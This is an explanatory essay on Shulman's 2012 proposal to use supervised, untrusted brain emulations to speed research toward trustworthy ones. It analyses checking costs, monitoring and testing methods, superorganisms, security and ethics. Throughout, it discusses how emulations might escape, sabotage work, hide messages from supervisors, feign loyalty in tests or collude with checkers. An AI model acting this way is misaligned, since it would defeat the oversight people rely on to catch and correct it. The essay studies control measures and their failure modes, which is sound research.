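# Carl Shulman's proposal to use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones

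## What did Shulman propose in 2012, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for making a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to do what that brain does. The word "emulation" can mean either the technique or the running model, which some older texts call an "upload". In December 2012 Carl Shulman gave a talk on the subject in Oxford. He was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that worked on the risks of advanced AI and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) considered a future in which nobody can safely rely on the first emulations able to do useful work. He argued that people could greatly shorten the wait for reliable emulations by having the unreliable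 ones do research under human supervision.

### Scan, model, run

Making an emulation takes three steps, which Hanson described in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay Shulman cites. First, researchers scan a real brain by taking it apart and recording its small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), the internal state of each unit and the connections between them. Next, they turn the scan into a model, which requires a rule for how each kind of unit changes state as it interacts with its neighbours. Then they run the model on a computer and connect it to substitutes for eyes, ears and hands. If the rules are good enough, the computer responds to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain, though it need not reproduce every detail.

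Engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it thinks. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing why the program does what it does. The engineers would then understand the emulation only at the lowest level, which matters when they try to improve it.

Shulman's 2012 argument depends only on how emulations behave, not on whether they feel anything. He also set that question aside in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), arguing that software behaving enough like a human brain could replace people in almost any cognitive task, whatever one thinks about its mental states.

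Unlike human workers, emulations could be copied and run at higher speeds. A person takes decades to raise and train, while a copy of a trained emulation could start work at once, so on Hanson's account their numbers could grow as fast as factories could make the hardware and buyers could pay for it. A faster computer would also run the same mind faster. Hanson sketched one design, assuming computers with nanoscale mechanical parts, in which an emulation in a body 7 millimetres tall moves about 260 times faster than a person and has a brain that keeps pace. Emulations could also do research, including research on their own successors, which might be better emulations or some other form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In his 2010 paper, Shulman wrote that standard economic models suggest an economy of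 emulations might double in size every few weeks or less.

### Useful before trustworthy

If emulations had that much power, the character of the first ones in wide use would matter a lot. In the abstract of his 2012 talk, Shulman names three properties that would make them reassuring: mental stability, humane moral sentiments, and loyalty either to the established order or to the human population. A trustworthy emulation, in his sense, has all three. He does not define the properties further, but their ordinary meanings are clear enough, and an emulation could lack any one of them while having the other two.

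A stable emulation does not break down or behave erratically under the odd conditions of its existence. Hanson expected instability in what he called proto-uploads, brain models that are almost good enough but get some important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He thought most of them would go mad or attempt suicide.

A loyal emulation does not turn against the people or institutions it works for. Shulman's "or" allows for loyalty either to whoever currently governs or to humanity at large, which are quite different. The difference matters because, as his 2010 paper explains, a government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies of one loyal emulation, and could use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state. Loyalty to the existing order is therefore good only if that order is good, so the separate requirement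 of humane moral sentiments is also needed.

The obvious way to get all three is to choose the right person to scan. Shulman contrasts the emulations he worries about with digital copies of people selected for their stability, loyalties and ethics. The copy must also be accurate, because an inaccurate copy of an admirable person may lack the traits that made the person admirable.

Shulman worries that engineers may build productive emulations before faithful ones. He suggests that early emulations might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" that their makers have gradually altered, often in novel ways, to perform better. The abstract does not explain how they would be altered, but his 2010 paper describes a process that fits. Developers change the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic differences. Most of the altered copies come out cognitively impaired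 or mentally ill, but a few are more productive. The developers delete the failures and build the next generation from the successes. After enough rounds, this produces a mind selected for how well it works and not for its character. Anna Salamon, a colleague of Shulman's, made the same point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, where she warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast".

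Most of Salamon's talk, though, assumes that emulations are faithful. She defines an emulation as a copy so exact that it has the original person's behaviour and goals, and she finds the technology attractive because we would know more about such copies than about other AI. Shulman's 2012 question concerns emulations that are not faithful copies.

### Why not simply wait?

A cautious developer could leave the flawed emulations unused until better ones are ready, but other developers might not. Shulman writes that a business or state that waits risks losing "an enormous competitive advantage", and the longer the wait, the more likely untrustworthy systems are to end up in wide use.

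The growth rates in Shulman's 2010 paper suggest why the advantage would be enormous. If an economy run on emulations doubles every four weeks, a country that starts 24 weeks before its rival will have doubled its economy six times, to 64 times its original size, when the rival begins. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that flawed emulations could sustain such growth. Shulman argued in 2010 that a large productivity lead could quickly give one nation dominant economic and military power, and that other nations might drop their own restrictions to avoid being left behind. Restraint would then last only as long as the least patient competitor kept to it, so a longer wait would make it more likely to fail.

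Salamon gives a more hopeful version of the same arithmetic in her talk. She notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a developer with a four-year lead had emulations running a thousand times faster than people, it would have the equivalent of four thousand years to design careful safety measures. Such a lead is good news if the developer is careful and its emulations are sound, but a reckless developer would have just as much time.

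Hanson had also argued against delay, but he was writing about governments that might ban or hold back emulation altogether. Without a world government or strong treaties, he argued, some country would develop it anyway. Because computers would keep improving in the meantime, the eventual change would be more sudden and would favour the first few emulations even more heavily. He therefore advised speeding the technology up. Shulman specifically wants to shorten the interval between the first useful emulations and the first trustworthy ones.

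### The argument in steps

Shulman's abstract is a few paragraphs of continuous prose. Set out as premises and a conclusion, with the unstated steps marked, the argument is:

1. Given abundant computing power, emulations could multiply very quickly, work faster than people and create more capable successors. It therefore matters a great deal whether the first widely deployed ones are trustworthy.
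2. Incremental progress may produce emulations that are productive but unstable or inhuman before it produces trustworthy ones.
3. Anyone who waits for trustworthy emulations risks losing an enormous competitive advantage, and a longer wait makes wide deployment of untrustworthy ones more likely.
4. Shortening the wait would therefore make that outcome less likely. (Unstated.)
5. Trustworthy, high-quality emulations could do anything a human development team could do, and do it faster in proportion to the hardware, apart from some bottlenecks.
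6. Low-fidelity emulations, which reproduce their source brains only loosely, could still be intelligent enough to do a good part of that work. (Partly unstated.)
7. Humans would have to supervise the work of untrusted emulations to prevent escape or sabotage, and this would slow the work down.
8. With suitable tools for supervision, a large speedup would remain.

Conclusion: supervised, untrusted emulations could greatly shorten the wait for trustworthy ones.

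The argument depends mostly on the claim that a large speedup would remain under supervision. Shulman asserts this in the abstract without giving a figure. His only number, a hundredfold speedup from a hundredfold improvement in hardware, is for emulations that need no supervision. The conclusion above also goes a little further than his closing sentence, where he promises "large speedups in research progress". It follows only if the faster research includes research on making emulations trustworthy. His title and his question about reducing the delay make it plain that he intended this.

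Shulman switches between "untrustworthy" and "untrusted", which mean different things. An untrustworthy emulation has something wrong with it, while an untrusted one may be decent. Its supervisors have no good way to tell, so they must treat it as untrustworthy.

Shulman's proposal addresses the risk that emulations may be unsafe even though they derive from human brains. He calls emulation "one possible route" to AGI, and the paper's abstract does not say whether emulations would arrive before other kinds of AI. He would keep untrusted emulations inside a project where people check what they do, and he hopes to avoid their wide deployment.

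### The works Shulman cites

For the idea of emulation, Shulman cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his 2010 paper, he describes it as an analysis of the scanning, computing and other requirements, with estimates suggesting that emulation might be feasible by the middle of this century.

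He cites Hanson's essay and I. J. Good's 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, for the claim that emulations could multiply, speed up and build better successors. The copying and speed come from Hanson, but he expected the age of uploads to end once people could write human-level AI or substantially redesign minds, and he found it hard to project beyond that point. The "intelligence explosion" comes from Good. As Yudkowsky, Salamon, Shulman and colleagues summarise the idea in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would then spot further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good predicted that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition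 close to Shulman's concern with loyalty.

The remaining citation, "Yudkowsky, 2008", supports the claim that unstable or inhuman emulations may come first. It is almost certainly Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), because that is the only work by Yudkowsky in the reference list of Shulman's 2010 paper. Shulman cites the chapter there when discussing altered emulations: if some alterations raise productivity but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values, competition could force people to adopt them widely. The chapter also warns more broadly about building minds by trial and error. In a draft of it, Yudkowsky (2006) described a path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate working algorithms without deeply understanding how the combined system works, yet believe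 it will be friendly. An emulation tuned for output by people who understand only its smallest parts would fit that description fairly well.

### The conference and the surviving record

Shulman spoke at AGI-Impacts, a conference on the impacts and risks of AGI held at St Anne's College, Oxford, on 10 and 11 December 2012. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) lists his talk there, and the abstract is dated 11 December. Oxford Martin School's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), the university's event page, lists the conference as the second part of AGI-12, the fifth annual conference of researchers trying to build general AI. The Future of Humanity Institute organised AGI-Impacts, with Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller in charge of the academic side. The call for papers asked whether "realistic AGI control methods" could lead to security protocols that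 people could implement, and Shulman's topic fits that question closely.

In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, his editorial for the special journal issue that followed, Müller (2014) reports that the organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. He wrote that there was a serious question whether rigorous work on the subject was possible yet. Of the 11 papers and two keynote talks, nine appeared in the journal. The others either missed the deadline or were rejected after a further review by the editor. Shulman's paper is not among the nine, and Müller does not give the reason. The issue's only article on emulation is Sandberg's, on the ethical status of emulated brains.

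Two primary sources for the proposal remain, a video of the talk and its abstract. The Future of Humanity Institute released the video, and a 2013 forum post, *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*, lists it with four others. The abstract is under 300 words and refers to "tools for human supervision" without naming any.

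## How could supervised emulations speed up research if nobody trusts them?

The benchmark for supervised emulations is the hundredfold speedup Shulman expects from trustworthy ones on hardware a hundred times faster. Even trustworthy emulations might have to wait for other programs to finish. A week-long simulation would feel like almost two years to researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. Untrusted emulations must also wait for their supervisors, who read and think at ordinary speed.

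### The cost of checking

A simple formula shows how much of that speedup checking could use up. It is an illustration and not Shulman's model. Suppose that human researchers would need T years for a project. Emulations running s times faster do the research in T/s years. People then spend rT years checking it, where r is the checking time as a fraction of the project's original length. The project takes T(r + 1/s) years in all, so

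speedup = 1 / (r + 1/s)

| Checking time, r | Speedup at s = 100 | A ten-year project at s = 100 takes | Speedup at s = 1,000 | Ceiling, 1/r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2.4 months | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.1 years | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 5.1 years | 1.996 | 2 |

Faster hardware shrinks only the 1/s term, so it can never raise the speedup above 1/r. If checking takes a tenth of the original project's length, making the hardware another ten times faster cuts only about a month from a thirteen-month project. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computing, where the part of a job that cannot go faster soon takes up most of the total time. If checking took as long as the original project, the emulations would save no time.

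Once emulations are fast, their supervisors gain most by lowering r, which they could do by hiring more checkers. If one team of checkers would need half the original project's length, ten teams sharing the work evenly would need a twentieth of it, and the speedup at s = 100 would rise from about 2 to about 17. Some checking has to happen in sequence, though, because supervisors may need to approve one stage before the next begins. If a fifth of the checking must happen in sequence, ten teams achieve a speedup of only 6.7, and adding more teams can't raise it above 9.1.

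Emulations could also keep working while people check their earlier results. With complete overlap, the project would take only as long as the slower of the two activities. This doubles the speedup from 50 to 100 when r is 0.01, but raises it only from 9.1 to 10 when r is 0.1, because the emulations would spend most of their time waiting anyway. The drawback is that when the checkers find a bad result, they must throw away everything built on it.

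The time other programs take to run enters the formula in the same way as checking time. Suppose that simulations take 5% of the original project's length however fast the researchers think. A trustworthy team then achieves a speedup of about 17 instead of 100, and supervision at r = 0.1 reduces that to about 6. Supervision therefore slows a project by a smaller factor when the project already has to wait for other things.

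Projects that need a lot of thought and little computing would gain the most. In the abstract of her talk, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon expected fast emulations to have far more researcher thinking per unit of computing power, and so to favour deep theoretical understanding over brute force. In the talk, she counted this as a safety advantage. Emulations speed up along with the computers they run on, so computers never get faster from the emulations' point of view, and the emulations have more time to keep track of the AI programs they experiment with.

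Checking also greatly reduces the advantage in Salamon's lead-time argument. Her figure of four thousand years assumes that nobody has to check the emulations' work. At the same thousandfold speed, if checking takes a tenth as long as people would take to do the work themselves, the overall speedup is 9.9, and a four-year lead produces about as much research as people would do in 40 years. If checking takes a hundredth as long, the figure is about 360 years. Either would still be a large advantage for a careful developer.

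### Where the tools come from

The size of the speedup therefore depends on how far supervisors can lower r without letting sabotage through. Shulman does not name any of his tools for this in the abstract, so the ones described here are reconstructed from two earlier works.

One is Salamon's talk, which MIRI (2014), the former Singularity Institute, places at the AGI-11 conference. The AGI Conference's *Schedule* (2011) dates it to 4 August 2011, sixteen months before Shulman's Oxford talk. The other is Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms. He had tried out its argument at an Oxford seminar that January, in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010), where he applied it to software minds in general.

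Salamon assumes that emulations are faithful copies of people, and Shulman's 2010 paper is mostly about emulations that consent to what is done with them. Neither work is about supervising emulations that nobody trusts. Such emulations might not consent, in which case their supervisors would have to impose the same methods on them.

### Choosing and testing

Supervisors could start by choosing carefully whom to emulate. In her abstract, Salamon suggests using existing knowledge of human psychology to plan this choice in advance. She also suggests designing institutions in which emulations best serve their own interests by advancing the institution's goals. An Econlib (2016) post on slavery and emulations describes a harsher version, in which people would at first control both which brains they copy and the copies' circumstances, and could select for docile personalities.

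Choosing a good person to emulate guarantees less when the emulation is only a loose copy of that person. But supervisors could still keep only the altered variants that do useful work and show no sign of hostility.

Emulations can also be tested in a way that human staff can't, because an emulation restarted from a saved state remembers nothing of the previous test. Salamon describes testing and retesting somebody by "booting them up from the beginning again", then placing them very carefully in roles within a larger system. She compares the result to the panopticon, a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and thinks emulations would make such controlled, predictable behaviour far easier to achieve than it has ever been with people.

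The saved state lets supervisors run controlled experiments. They can put the same mind in the same situation twice and change a single detail, such as whether it appears to have access to the outside network. If its behaviour changes, they know that detail caused it. They can also estimate how often rare behaviour occurs. Suppose an emulation would betray its supervisors in 1% of situations of a certain type. It would have about a 5% chance of behaving well in all of 300 independent tests of that type, so passing them all would be fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower. With enough hardware, 300 copies running at a hundred times human speed could each live through a staged day in about 15 minutes. All this assumes that the emulation cannot tell a test from real work, and ensuring that is a serious problem in itself.

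In his 2010 paper, Shulman expects developers to combine exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations with direct observation of the emulation software to form a clear picture of a copy's loyalties. Supervisors could stop an emulation at any moment and inspect every cell of its simulated brain, which an employer cannot do with a human worker. They would still have to interpret what they found, and engineers who understand an emulation only at the level of its smallest parts might not recognise a disloyal thought.

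### Recording and comparing

A computer can record everything an emulation does, but people cannot read it all. Ten emulations running at a hundred times human speed would produce a thousand days of activity every day. Supervisors would need a way to choose which records to read.

Supervisors could give several emulations the same task, prevent them from communicating, and examine where their answers differ. If only one plants a flaw, comparing the answers would expose it. This works badly if all the emulations are copies from one saved state, since they share the same motives and might independently plant the same flaw. Emulations of different people would be less likely to do so.

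Emulations could also watch each other. In his 2010 paper, Shulman describes such a system for a different purpose, enforcing treaties between countries that distrust each other. Each country contributes copies of its emulations to a joint inspection team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering. Every member can see the incoming sensory data and has an independent way to warn the outside world if the others cheat. Messages are public, and they are short so that nobody can hide a code in them. The inspectors regularly return to a saved state, so a country can let them in without worrying that they will later use what they learned to attack it.

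A research project could borrow almost all of this. Emulations with different origins would check the work at high speed, and people would look mainly at the cases where the checkers disagreed or raised an alarm. This could lower r a great deal, because most checking would no longer happen at human speed. It would fail if the checkers conspired with the workers, which is why the short public messages and the independent alarms matter. In her abstract, Salamon also hopes that fast, numerous emulations could more easily monitor later, less humanlike AGI, though she has in mind carefully chosen emulations.

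### Putting saved states to work

A worker's performance varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction. In his 2010 paper, Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state regularly and finding the moment when it works best. Whenever a short task comes up, a fresh copy starts from that moment, does the task and is deleted, which frees the computer for the next copy. He estimates that this might make emulations several times more productive on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, an emulation could learn what the job requires, and its managers could then save its state and use copies for the separate parts.

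The same procedure would help supervisors. A copy that exists for an hour has little time to plan an escape, and it cannot pass its plans to the next copy unless it hides a message in its work. Its values also have less time to change. Since every copy starts from the same state, supervisors can test that state thoroughly once and then use it thousands of times. Salamon's talk includes the same idea, with a darker joke that Big Brother could restart people from disk to keep their goals as he wanted them.

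Shulman also proposes trying different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of one emulation, then building the next generation from the copies that perform best. Research depends on learning, but each time an emulation learns something important and its supervisors save a new state, they need to test that state too. Supervisors who frequently save new states get better researchers but spend more time on testing.

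Suppose the project needs a better rule for how a hormone affects one type of neuron, the sort of detail that Hanson expected early emulations to get wrong. Supervisors might restart three emulations of different people, each on an isolated computer, and have each work for a hundred hours of its own time, which takes one hour of real time. The supervisors then compare the three proposed rules, test them on measurements of real tissue that the emulations have never seen, keep the best rule and delete the working copies. Checking takes little work here because the supervisors can rely mostly on the measurements. If the job were to design a whole system of motivation, they would have no such measurements to compare it with, and r would be much higher.

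### Groups that accept deletion

Routine deletion would go more smoothly if the emulations did not mind it. In his 2010 paper, Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He argues that competition would tend to produce superorganisms even if nobody planned them.

An emulation that values its own survival would rather escape than let a well-rested copy replace it. Shulman had already written about this danger in a 2008 post. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] "Evicting" brain emulations* summarises its argument that newer models would push out older ones, which would probably resent it and could be dangerous if they were smarter, faster and better unified than people. A superorganism avoids this conflict. It can delete and replace its members freely, so it gets more work out of the same computers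 and can run the large teaching experiments that further improve later generations.

In an open market, that advantage could drive everyone else out. As long as an emulation earns more than its computer's rent, somebody can profit by running another copy, so copies multiply until wages fall to roughly the rent. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns a dollar an hour and pays all of it in rent. A superorganism that gets three dollars' worth of work from the same computer can offer two dollars in rent and still profit, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run. These figures are invented, but a modest advantage is enough for Shulman's argument. A superorganism could also limit copies of an improved worker to keep that worker's wages high enough to fund further experiments, while other developers would need patents and courts to stop unlicensed copying.

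Shulman extends the argument to war between two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Individuals who care about their own lives would regard that loss as a catastrophe. For a superorganism, which could soon replace the dead with new copies, it would be no worse than an ordinary day of deletions.

Shulman thinks such willingness could be found in real people. Some philosophers hold that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so losing one copy while another carries on is like forgetting an evening. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people might consider deletion to be death and accept it anyway, as a soldier may accept death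 for a country.

Hanson doubted most of this. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that evolution and human organisations both achieve strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones. Copies that adapt to different jobs may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation that it will start with certain resources and that its life will end when it can no longer pay for them. This would still favour people who peacefully accept such deals, but it would not require devotion to a group.

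Hanson's argument is stronger against a superorganism that spans a civilisation than against one inside a laboratory. He grants that workers trained for the same range of tasks may all be copies of one emulation, and that they would coordinate somewhat more easily. A supervised research project is about that size. Another of his objections applies directly to research. If managers keep returning to one saved state, they lose what the copies learned in different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge several specialists into one mind, so he expects much less innovation. Contracts are also a weaker substitute in Shulman's 2012 setting, because an unstable or hostile emulation may break them.

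A superorganism could be very useful or very dangerous for human control. If its shared values are good and well tested, frequent resets would keep them from drifting. Shulman argues that such groups could enforce limits on dangerous technology, solve coordination problems that defeat ordinary governments, and prevent a ruthless competition among emulations that would otherwise wear away everything people value. But the same unity would make it easier for a group with bad values to take and keep control. He therefore advises shaping the character of the earliest emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation", so that any superorganisms that form later have values closer to human ones.

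Supervisors of untrusted emulations would face two risks in the same project. A copy that cares mainly about itself has a reason to escape before it is deleted. A copy that accepts deletion lacks that reason, but if it is loyal to its fellow copies rather than its supervisors, it might use its last hour to hide something in its work that helps the others.

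## What must be true for untrusted emulations to yield trustworthy ones?

Even if supervisors catch every act of sabotage, they must still be able to recognise a trustworthy emulation when the project produces one, and to justify what they did to the emulations that helped. In his abstract, Shulman says little about the assumptions behind his conclusion apart from the cost of supervision. Most of the objections and replies come from other writers or follow from the set-up itself.

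### Checking must cost less than doing

Some research is easy to check without trusting the emulation that did it. Suppose an emulation has to choose the time step of a brain simulation, which is the amount of simulated time each calculation covers. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) explains that too large a step makes neurons fire together when they should not, and that this fault gradually disappears as the step shrinks. A supervisor can therefore rerun the model with a smaller step and see whether the result changes.

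Deciding whether a finished emulation is good enough is much harder. Linssen and Koene describe dozens of possible tests, from the timing of nerve signals to memory, planning and social understanding. They point out that no standard set exists and nobody knows which scores would be adequate. They conclude that a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient.

In *Faithful simulation*, Yudkowsky (2016) poses a similar problem more formally, asking how to instruct a powerful AI to simulate a scanned brain accurately enough that the simulation is not psychotic. The simulation is adequate if using it in place of the original process changes the expected value of the result by no more than some small amount. Yudkowsky notes that "adequate" is value-laden, because people must know what they want from the simulation before they can say which errors matter. For example, forgetting a street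 name may not make an emulation any worse than the original, but an equally small error in its capacity for guilt might.

A small amount of research that is hard to check can eliminate most of the speedup. Suppose people can check 90% of a project in a hundredth of the time they would need to do it, but the remaining 10% takes as long to check as to do. On hardware a hundred times faster, the whole project then goes about 8 times faster, compared with 50 times if all of it were easy to check. If only 1% is hard to check, the project goes about 33 times faster.

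The best reply is that the supervisors can avoid much of the hard part by copying a good character instead of designing one. Shulman hints at this when he contrasts early emulations with digital copies of carefully selected people. If the supervisors want a faithful copy of someone they already trust, they need the untrusted emulations only to make the copying more accurate, not to judge what a good character is. People can test much of that work against measurements of real brains, but the measurements might miss the errors that affect character.

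### Good behaviour in tests must last

An advantage of Shulman's approach is that the untrusted workers never have to pass a test for release, because they stay under supervision. But somebody must eventually decide that a new emulation no longer needs supervision, having only ever observed it under supervision. Tests provide different amounts of evidence about its stability, its loyalty and whether its values are humane.

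Stability is the easiest to test. An emulation that is breaking down usually has little reason to hide it and may be unable to. Supervisors can also watch an emulation for as long as they plan to use it, because at a hundred times human speed it lives through 50 years of working life in six months. The main danger is that the tests leave out a condition the emulation will meet later, or a symptom nobody thought to look for. Linssen and Koene expect uploading itself to change a person's personality, needs and goals, and they warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might have mental disorders unknown in nature. Psychologists designed the existing tests for human disorders, so those tests might miss new ones.

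Loyalty is harder to test because a disloyal emulation has a reason to pass. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, compare such an emulation to a prisoner who behaves well without sharing the prison's aims. Linssen and Koene note that test designers can look for inconsistent or exaggerated answers, and saved states would let supervisors repeat the tests many times. This probably works better against a careless pretender than a careful one.

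An emulation could also be sincere during the tests and change later. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* warns that an emulation might amass a great deal of power, which has tended to corrupt people. Testing an emulation that has no power gives little evidence of how it would act with power. Supervisors could give it responsibility gradually, but each step would increase the harm it could do if they had misjudged it.

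The result of a loyalty test also depends on who designs it. A company's emulation might pass easily because it follows every instruction, reports its own mistakes and turns down bribes from competitors. If the directors then ordered it to help them overturn an election, the same loyalty would lead it to obey. An emulation loyal to humanity would refuse, and might therefore fail the company's test if the test included such orders. Independent testers could look for these refusals and count them in the emulation's favour, but they would need access that a company or government in a race may not want to give.

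Humane values are the hardest to test for, because a callous but clever emulation could describe kind behaviour perfectly well. Training may make the tests less informative, since developers who keep altering an emulation until it gives the right answers may end up with one that is only good at tests. A human candidate, by contrast, has decades of past conduct, much of it from times when nobody was testing. An accurate copy of that person would inherit the character behind the conduct, so the best way to test a faithful emulation for humane values may be to check how accurately it copies the person.

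### Choosing whom to scan

If the final emulation is to copy a trusted person, somebody has to choose that person. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, based their selection criteria on how people had chosen astronauts, judges and the DNA donors for the Human Genome Project. They want volunteers aged 21 to 65 with a long record of being satisfied with their lives, who care about other people's welfare and have little interest in power. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, any of several psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violent crime. They would also exclude members of the research team and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer and whom colleagues could not judge objectively.

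Selection would have three stages. A worldwide call for applicants would be followed by personality tests, made long and tedious to put off people who are not serious. The remaining candidates would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project can manage, so that the researchers can see how they normally behave. Feygin and colleagues would like the first person uploaded to have experience in AI research, and ideally they would upload a whole team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one emulation behaves badly.

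These criteria are sensible guesses. Feygin and colleagues offer no evidence about which human traits would survive being copied, sped up and put to work in a computer, and nobody could have any yet. Some of their preferences also fit poorly with Shulman's. They favour people who value achievement, novelty and independent thought over tradition, partly because research links those values to life satisfaction. A supervisor who wants loyalty to the existing order might prefer people with nearly the opposite values.

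The circumstances of scanning would also affect who volunteers, as people have pointed out in online discussions of emulation. Early scans may destroy the brain, so volunteers may be unusually willing to take risks. If developers plan to improve emulations by trial and error, they will also need people who are not horrified at the thought of many damaged copies of themselves. Both effects would tend to screen out cautious people. Feygin and colleagues propose a long final stage, which they hope will lead candidates with doubts to withdraw, and this might screen out more cautious people. On the other hand, many people enthusiastic about uploading also worry about AI safety, and scanning brains already preserved after death would remove the risk to living volunteers.

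Choosing the source person carefully helps much less with a low-fidelity emulation. Feygin and colleagues assume a copy "indistinguishable from the original brain", which Shulman's early emulations would not be. If each round of alteration has a 5% chance of damaging the source person's loyalty, the loyalty has only about a 36% chance of being intact after 20 rounds. Starting with a decent person is still better than starting with a cruel one, and supervisors can compare the altered copy with its source to see how much it has changed. But they can't treat the person's good record as the emulation's own. The choice of person therefore matters most at the end of Shulman's plan, when the copying has become accurate.

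### Keeping the computers secure

Supervision is useless if somebody can steal an emulation and run it elsewhere. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger of emulation in general depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors' time, but is more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. A thief who took over enough computers could run a large population of emulations without paying for any of the hardware.

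Linssen and Koene doubt that anyone will achieve complete security, because attackers improve along with defenders. But a supervised project has an easier task than society as a whole, because it could keep its emulations on a limited number of isolated machines, while a world that used emulations everywhere would have to protect nearly all its computers. The project would need to protect its stored scans and saved states just as carefully, since one stolen file could be enough to start an unsupervised copy.

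For the same reason, a supervised project may have to keep more secrets than Eckersley and Sandberg would like. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, and warn that openness may be more dangerous otherwise. But even with excellent security, publishing the software for a productive, untrustworthy emulation would let others run it without supervision.

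Eckersley and Sandberg also think that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Under Shulman's proposal, supervisors could more easily keep up with emulations that think at roughly human speed, and a competitor's head start would matter less. But the large speedup that Shulman hopes for comes from fast hardware, so the emulations would also get less done in the same time.

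They also suggest, less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Emulation would then begin with a larger population, presumably because many scans would already exist when the modelling worked. But scanning first could make Shulman's problem worse, since developers with plenty of scans and a poor understanding of them would be well placed to build emulations that work but are not faithful.

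### Whether the work is permissible

In her talk on emulation and AI safety, Salamon said that moral objections might prevent people from testing and controlling emulations in the ways she described. Sandberg (2014) surveys these objections in *Ethics of brain emulations*. He starts with emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain, and proposes to judge their treatment by analogy with that of real animals. His rule of thumb, quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge, is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. In a passage quoted in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he reasons that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, then pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse.

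By the same analogy, a human emulation deserves the same treatment as a person. Bradley and Saad explore what this would mean with an imagined example set in 2080. A company called OpenMind combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. Her processing is chaotic at first. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis, and it becomes coherent after about another million.

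OpenMind then tests Emma in virtual settings, often letting her believe she has escaped. When she makes a bad choice, engineers erase her memory, adjust the parameters of her simulated brain and test her again. They regularly erase her memory even when she behaves well, so she has no chance to form plans. They also restart her from her most productive states and give parts of research problems to short-lived copies, much as Shulman suggested in his 2010 paper. The last stage of testing before her full release takes about ten billion subjective years, spread over many copies.

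Bradley and Saad use the story to identify ten wrongs that developers could easily commit while trying to align an AI system (give it suitable goals). They do not predict that the story will happen. Shulman's proposal relies more on checking emulations' work than on changing their goals, so some of the wrongs apply to it more than others. The last column of the table extends their argument to his proposal.

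| Wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma | Would supervised research involve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, foreseeing the harm | Yes, if supervisors foresee similar harm |
| Destruction | Deletes many copies | Yes, if supervisors delete working copies |
| Suffering | Uses fear, stress and grief to change and test her | Likely in faulty emulations, even if nobody intends it |
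| Deception | Makes tests look like real life | Yes, for tests that she must not recognise |
| Brainwashing | Erases beliefs that conflict with its goals | Less, if supervisors leave her values alone |
| Surveillance | Monitors her actions and thoughts constantly | Yes |
| Exploitation | Uses her labour without fair pay or free consent | Yes, unless she can refuse and receives fair pay |
| Confinement | Keeps her in a secure laboratory and virtual worlds | Yes |
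| Stunting | Limits her abilities, including self-improvement | Probably, where an ability seems dangerous |
| Disenfranchisement | Gives her no vote, property or say over her treatment | Yes, under present law |

They add an eleventh challenge, which is to show that nothing else is wrong. A mind with such an unusual history might suffer in ways that people can't imagine. This is especially worrying for low-fidelity emulations, which may spend their whole existence in something like Emma's disordered early states.

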